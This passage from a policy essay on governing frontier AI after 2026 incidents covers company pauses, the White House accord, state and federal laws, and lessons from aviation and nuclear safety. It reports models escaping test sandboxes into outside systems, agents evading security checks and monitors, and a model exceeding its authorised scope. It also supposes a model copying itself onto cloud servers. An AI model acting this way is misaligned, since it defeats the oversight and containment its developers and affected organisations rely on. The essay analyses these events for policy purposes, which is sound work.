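A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown software flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

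The pause produced some real safety work. It also revealed a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI contacted them, so the 11-day pause also benefited people who had never used OpenAI's models.

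OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to restart training. On 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, it told the public that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The statement may well be accurate, but OpenAI had wanted to resume training, and a day before the statement METR and Redwood had described a weakness in its monitoring.

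OpenAI made a more expensive decision in late September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A company that cared only about appearances could have released it with a warning. Shelving it cost OpenAI less than it might have, though, because the company had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

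### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor models during training and use to prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems. At each company, an internal team is to check that this monitoring works, an external auditor is to assess it independently, and a board committee is to review the audits and ensure that problems are fixed.

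Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

The accord had no firm timetable until administration officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that date how they will run their internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then.

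These dates at least let anyone check whether a company has done what it promised. An auditor's name is easy to confirm, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder unless the company publishes it. Comparing six companies will be harder still, because each has written its own minimum standards.

The US government had been moving towards voluntary oversight before the July breach. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to develop a system in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February. It is also to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI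 companies.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel testimony and documents. It is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to use that power on their executives. The investigation could establish whether a company misled its customers about safety, but a company that is honest with its customers can still run a dangerous test.

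### The duties that already bind

The main legal duties written for frontier AI developers come from laws that legislators had passed before the 2026 incidents.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission |
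| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

Illinois was also preparing its own bill, SB 315. No large AI disaster prompted any of these laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Like the earthquake codes of the Pacific Northwest, these laws grew out of expert warnings and may be easier to weaken than laws that follow a disaster.

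It isn't clear that the California and EU rules would have required OpenAI to report the July breach, the most serious incident of 2026. Legislators wrote the rules mainly for products in use, and the breach began in a test. California's definition of a critical incident covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, none of which the breach caused. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. The EU act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that carried out most of the breach was unreleased.

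The penalties also differ in size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face all the duties. The EU can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of its other AI rules. Those for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in 2025 because the technical standards were not ready, and the July breach did not stop it.

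### The bills in Congress

In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

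On 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as drafted might not have covered it.

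Two other proposals would create a permanent body to investigate incidents. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September, would set up an independent five-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

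Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect computer networks. The board would identify the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It could not regulate anyone or assign civil or criminal liability, and a majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

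The bill was a response to the AI breaches and also, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, to a series of technology outages. Lawmakers introduced it with three related bills, one of which would help agencies see which AI agents are running on their networks, limit the agents' access and shut them off (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

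The United States had a similar body until recently. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, studied major hacks and published three reports, including one that sharply criticized Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so, like Project Impact, it had no legal protection. A board established by Congress would have that protection, but it would still need access to evidence, which the old board could not subpoena.

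Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to prevent incidents by having the government examine models before release. Their bill of 10 November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it could also allow models to be released before an understaffed agency has finished reviewing them.

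None of these bills had become law by early December, and like the aviation bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove some protections. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of risks. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

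Public attention had not faded by the November elections, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus can start work quickly, but it has no investigators and will have to rely on its members' contacts.

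### Money and people

A government that investigates AI companies needs specialists whom those companies would also like to hire. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since had about £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which is at least ten times the American institute's funding that year. In 2025 the government removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a greater role in promoting the industry.

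CISA, which would host the ROOT CAUSE board, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026 senators proposed giving the agency about $2.68 billion for the coming year and protecting its staffing. One of the bills introduced with the ROOT CAUSE Act would start a pilot scheme for CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

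Company spending on safety is much harder to measure. The leading developers don't publish comparable figures for safety staff, budgets or computing power, and a total would be easy to inflate, since the same engineer may make a model both safer and more useful. Former employees can describe what the work is like. After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports published with its new models, wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was "broken" and that it hurried from one launch to the next without enough care. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he found less redundancy and rigour at OpenAI and its competitors than at a nuclear plant.

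People who leave in protest are not representative of a company's staff, and Robinson could not observe OpenAI's competitors as closely as his own employer. But his complaint resembles the one Leike made two years earlier from a different job, and OpenAI's account of the signs it missed in May is consistent with both complaints. The resources that OpenAI moved to safety in August may have improved matters. To show that they stay there, OpenAI would have to publish every year, using the same definition, the share of its staff and computing power devoted to safety.

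## Which of these lessons carry over to AI

Most proposals to borrow a safety institution for AI rely on the argument that the institution worked in another field under certain conditions, that AI meets those conditions, and that the institution should therefore work for AI. The first premise is less certain than advocates usually admit, since nobody has measured how much INPO contributed to the improvement in American reactors. But the second premise is more likely to be false, and we can check it one condition at a time.

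### Seven conditions

| Condition | Where it holds best | How far frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent near misses | Aviation | Largely. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but companies have no shared definition of a near miss. |
| Errors that people can survive and correct | Aviation | So far. Experts disagree about more capable systems. |
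| Technology that changes slowly | Buildings and reactors | No. Developers release new models every few months. |
| A measurable hazard | Aviation and, in part, earthquakes | Partly. Testers can count failures on a set task, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. |
| Few and visible operators | Nuclear power | Yes for training the most capable models, no for using them or running models that anyone can download. |
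| A shared reputation | Nuclear power | Uncertain. No AI accident has yet closed a rival's business. |
| Investigators with access | Aviation | Only when the company agrees. |

No institution needs all seven. Confidential reporting depends on near misses happening regularly, but it can work with thousands of operators. Peer review is easier when there are only a few operators and they worry about their shared reputation.

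Some conditions are also easier to change than others. Aviation investigators can examine wreckage and recordings because governments gave them that right, and Congress could give AI investigators a similar right. Governments could also slow the release of new models, but that would cost companies and their customers much more.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the fields differ. It may supply concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, or make an ambitious proposal seem worth discussing. It can also show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

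This is a good defence of the research, but a legislator who wants to copy an institution still needs to know whether it would work. The review also covered only works that used nuclear history to give advice about AI, so it was likely to find the comparison useful. Many of the criticisms concern nuclear weapons, where the difficulty is verifying what a rival state has. They matter less for reactor safety, and Hatz found that researchers who drew on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic.

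### A new model every few months

Suppose a company gives a new model 300 test tasks, and the model never tries to leave its restricted environment. By the rule of three, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the model would try to leave in fewer than about 1 per cent of such tasks. That is weak assurance if customers will give the model a million similar tasks, since a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 attempts.

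If the company releases a model every four months and tests each one this way, it will have 1,800 clean runs from six models after two years. It can pool these results if all six models would fail for the same reasons, and the upper bound then falls to about 1 in 600. But if each model would fail for different reasons, the first 1,500 runs are not evidence about the newest model, and its upper bound is still 1 per cent.

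Lessons from real AI failures probably carry over in part. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into other organisations' systems from tests that should have contained them, so a lesson about isolating tests would apply to later models and to other companies. But a more capable model may find a way out that earlier models missed, in which case the earlier models' clean record would make the test environment look safer than it was.

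Boeing made a similar mistake with the software behind the 737 MAX crashes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company pointed regulators to the system's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46. The version in the MAX had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots.

Unlike reactor operators, AI developers can run tests in bulk, which is a large advantage. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 1 in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure, or a month at 100,000 runs a day. But these runs would prove little if the tasks were easier than real ones, or if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

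### Confidential reporting and independent investigation

Hassan Shahidi, who heads the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, thinks aviation's practice of investigating accidents without assigning blame is particularly relevant to AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (2026). The newsletter Regroup Playbook similarly argues that AI companies might disclose problems before they spread to other countries if honest admissions of mistakes couldn't be used against them in court. Regulators would still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

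AI already has a public incident database, the AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's. It collects news reports of harm and near-harm involving AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and agreed with critics that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to avoid repeating a mistake.

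Since 2023 the database's editors have also tried to record how the companies involved respond. They had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

The database is more useful for studying how people react to harm. Some of the strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. Large companies often gave no formal response, even though they were easy to identify. These patterns may not hold more widely, because the incidents come almost entirely from English-language news.

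One AI accident produced detailed technical lessons. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Macrae identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal crash of this kind, ranging from the technology to the company's culture. He could do this because official investigators had published their findings. Car crashes are more familiar than network break-ins, but the case suggests that the main thing missing in AI is investigators with access.

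Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law giving a government agency that access. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the company might claim that the model cannot help someone without specialist training find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, a power the NTSB lacks.

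This definition would capture near misses, but it depends on what the company chooses to claim, and few incidents would contradict a vague case. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the July breach. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for models they use internally, which looks essential after the events of 2026.

The most serious objection to confidential reporting is that the frontier AI industry may be too small for it. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only about half a dozen American companies train the most capable models, so readers may guess which one a report describes. That company's customers might sue, and its rivals might learn something valuable about how it trains models. INPO has managed a similar problem among a few dozen nuclear plant owners by keeping its reports within the industry and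 leaving out the plant's name. AI companies could likewise share a failure's cause and remedy without describing the model.

Employees are easier to protect because there are many more of them. Kroll and colleagues argue that self-regulation becomes symbolic when experts inside a company cannot speak and act freely. A confidential channel for employees would also help when managers decide not to report a problem, as happened at Chubu Electric, where a whistleblower told the regulator about the false earthquake data.

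### Peer review between AI companies

David Victor, the INPO adviser, wants the largest American AI companies to form a small consortium that would review its members' work and later expand. In the Los Angeles Times, he distinguishes learning about new risks, which is INPO's role, from imposing binding rules and penalties. He thinks the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would do similar work to INPO's inspectors but would not be independent enough.

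Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, proposes in Live Science that companies evaluate one another's models before release and agree on limits for certain capabilities. Independent auditors would check that the companies complied.

Reactor owners lend their experts to INPO, but AI companies would hesitate to do the same because their engineers know valuable secrets. Victor accepts this and suggests the consortium hire its own staff instead. He believes enough good engineers care about AI safety to fill the jobs if the pay is competitive.

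A harder objection, which Bhardwaj raises himself, is that companies could use a safety body to hold back smaller rivals or to look responsible while avoiding regulation. He replies that peer review works only alongside transparency, outside verification and a government that can enforce the rules. The United States does not yet meet those conditions for AI. To Victor, the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president.

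The formula for shared losses suggests how strong enforcement might have to be. Suppose releasing a model before it is ready earns a company $500 million but adds $1 billion to the expected losses of an industry of six companies. The company bears a sixth of those losses, about $167 million, so it still gains $333 million. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of catching the company, the penalty would have to exceed $667 million to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small, and the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be enough only for a company with turnover above about $22 billion.

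Companies may also care less about a shared reputation than the early history of INPO suggests. According to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, only one of nine new American nuclear companies has joined INPO, while every earlier operator joined. Some may join once they have more for inspectors to see. But a new company has less business to lose from an industry-wide shutdown, and many new companies are entering AI.

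Peer review suits some AI risks better than others. Victor told KPBS that nuclear power mainly offers lessons about operating a technology, whereas AI also involves risks from inventing it, for which genetic engineering may be a better guide. Visiting experts could check how a company isolates its tests or responds to warnings from staff, but they might be no better than the company at predicting what a model still in training will be able to do.

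### Rules that renew themselves

The nearest AI equivalent of a building code would be a law requiring each new model to meet the latest edition of a technical standard. Ortega's national security case partly resembles this, because a company would have to write one before releasing each frontier system, whether or not the public was paying attention.

AI standards are hard to write fast enough, and delays in writing them have already held up some of the EU's AI rules. The main American model building code has a new edition every three years. A company that released an AI model every four months would release nine in that time.

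Standards would last longer if they covered the precautions around a model. A requirement to isolate tests from the internet, or to record everything an agent does, need not change with every release. Such rules would also address the danger, emphasised by Kroll and colleagues, that parts can each work as intended and still combine to cause an accident. For example, a model that passes every test may be dangerous when a customer connects it to a payment system and lets it work unsupervised.

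Kroll and colleagues also give an example from software. In site reliability engineering, a method associated with Google, managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures use up this allowance, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

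Engineers therefore don't have to win the same argument before every launch. But the method works partly because an outage costs the company money, and a break-in at another company may cost it much less. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's own interests, the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation.

AI is easier to regulate than buildings in one respect. Unsafe old buildings can stay in use for decades, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer in a day. However, a company cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

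### An international body like ICAO

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree rules for international flight. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two countries never fully resolved this dispute, but the conference's technical committees agreed on rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting organisation, ICAO, now maintains standards in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, and national regulators enforce them.

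Regroup Playbook proposes a similar division for AI, in which governments would negotiate common safety rules through one body and deal with their disputes over chips and exports elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders have suggested a more ambitious body, modeled on the IAEA, that would inspect AI systems and restrict their use. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review doubt that nuclear-style inspection would work, because software is much harder to track than uranium.

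Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft, but governments don't agree on how much priority to give AI safety. He expects any global system to fail without the United States and China. Countries had a practical reason to follow ICAO's standards because airlines need permission to land abroad, whereas people can download an AI model in another country without anyone's permission.

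After the Second World War, the United States proposed an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study that Hatz cites. China might view strict limits on new AI models the same way while American companies are ahead.

Tan suggests that the two countries begin by themselves and bring in others later. They could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and promising to notify each other when one occurs, which would give neither side much advantage. Hatz describes Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. A notification agreement would need much less trust than joint testing of models.

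### Plans for when prevention fails

In 2026 a communications fault disrupted American radar and radio links, and the FAA ordered the longest nationwide ground stop since 2001. More than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours, according to Regroup Playbook, because controllers and airlines had standing procedures. AI companies, cloud providers and the organisations their systems might harm have no comparable shared procedures.

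In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that this lack of coordination is a serious weakness. AI companies have concentrated on prevention, such as testing models and setting conditions for their release. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best investment against the worst risks, but thinks extra effort might now achieve more in coordinating the response. A company bears the whole cost of such preparation, while most of the benefit goes to others.

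The paper proposes a public registry of emergency plans. Independent experts would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Suppose a model copied itself onto a cloud provider's computers. Its developer might expect the provider to shut the copy down, while the provider waited for the developer to identify the right machines. If both had filed plans, an official could notice before an emergency that each was relying on the other to act first.

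Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. Companies would probably resist, because a published plan limits their freedom to respond as they think best. Plans can also weaken safety. Mengesha points to Anthropic's proposal that a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without them.

The evidence for the registry is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know where the danger threshold was or how bad the consequences would be, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. A registry could show companies what others plan to do, but not where the threshold is.

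### Two reasons for rejecting the comparison

Some people think AI's worst case would leave no opportunity to learn, because a highly capable system that escaped human control might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Mengesha makes a milder argument, that AI institutions may not be able to learn by doing the way institutions in other fields did, because failures could become more severe and leave less time to respond.

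This objection applies most strongly to relying on disasters to improve safety. Aviation also learns from near misses, but that works for AI only if small failures share causes with the worst ones. The July breach suggests that some do, since OpenAI's agents tried to avoid automated security checks, and the same behavior would be dangerous in a far more capable system. But a remedy that works on today's models may not work on later ones. If the objection is right, developers need strong evidence that a far more capable system is safe before they train or use it. Hatz cites Ord's argument that they should not leave safety research until the last moment, because secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project and rivals would probably stay close behind.

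Kroll and colleagues object from the opposite direction. They reject discussion of AI as a disaster in itself and of risks from hypothetical inventions, because they think it distracts from how existing systems cause harm. One of their examples is a health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to judge how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to use established safety-engineering methods, and they criticise the belief that AI is too new for these to apply.

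Their objection is weaker for hacking, since AI agents have now broken into real organisations, but the evidence for human extinction or a permanent loss of control is still mostly theoretical. This lack of evidence matters more for expensive measures. A reporting and investigation system that cost $20 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $200 million incident each decade, whatever the risk of extinction. Slowing the whole industry could cost many billions, and the case for that depends much more on how likely the worst outcomes are.
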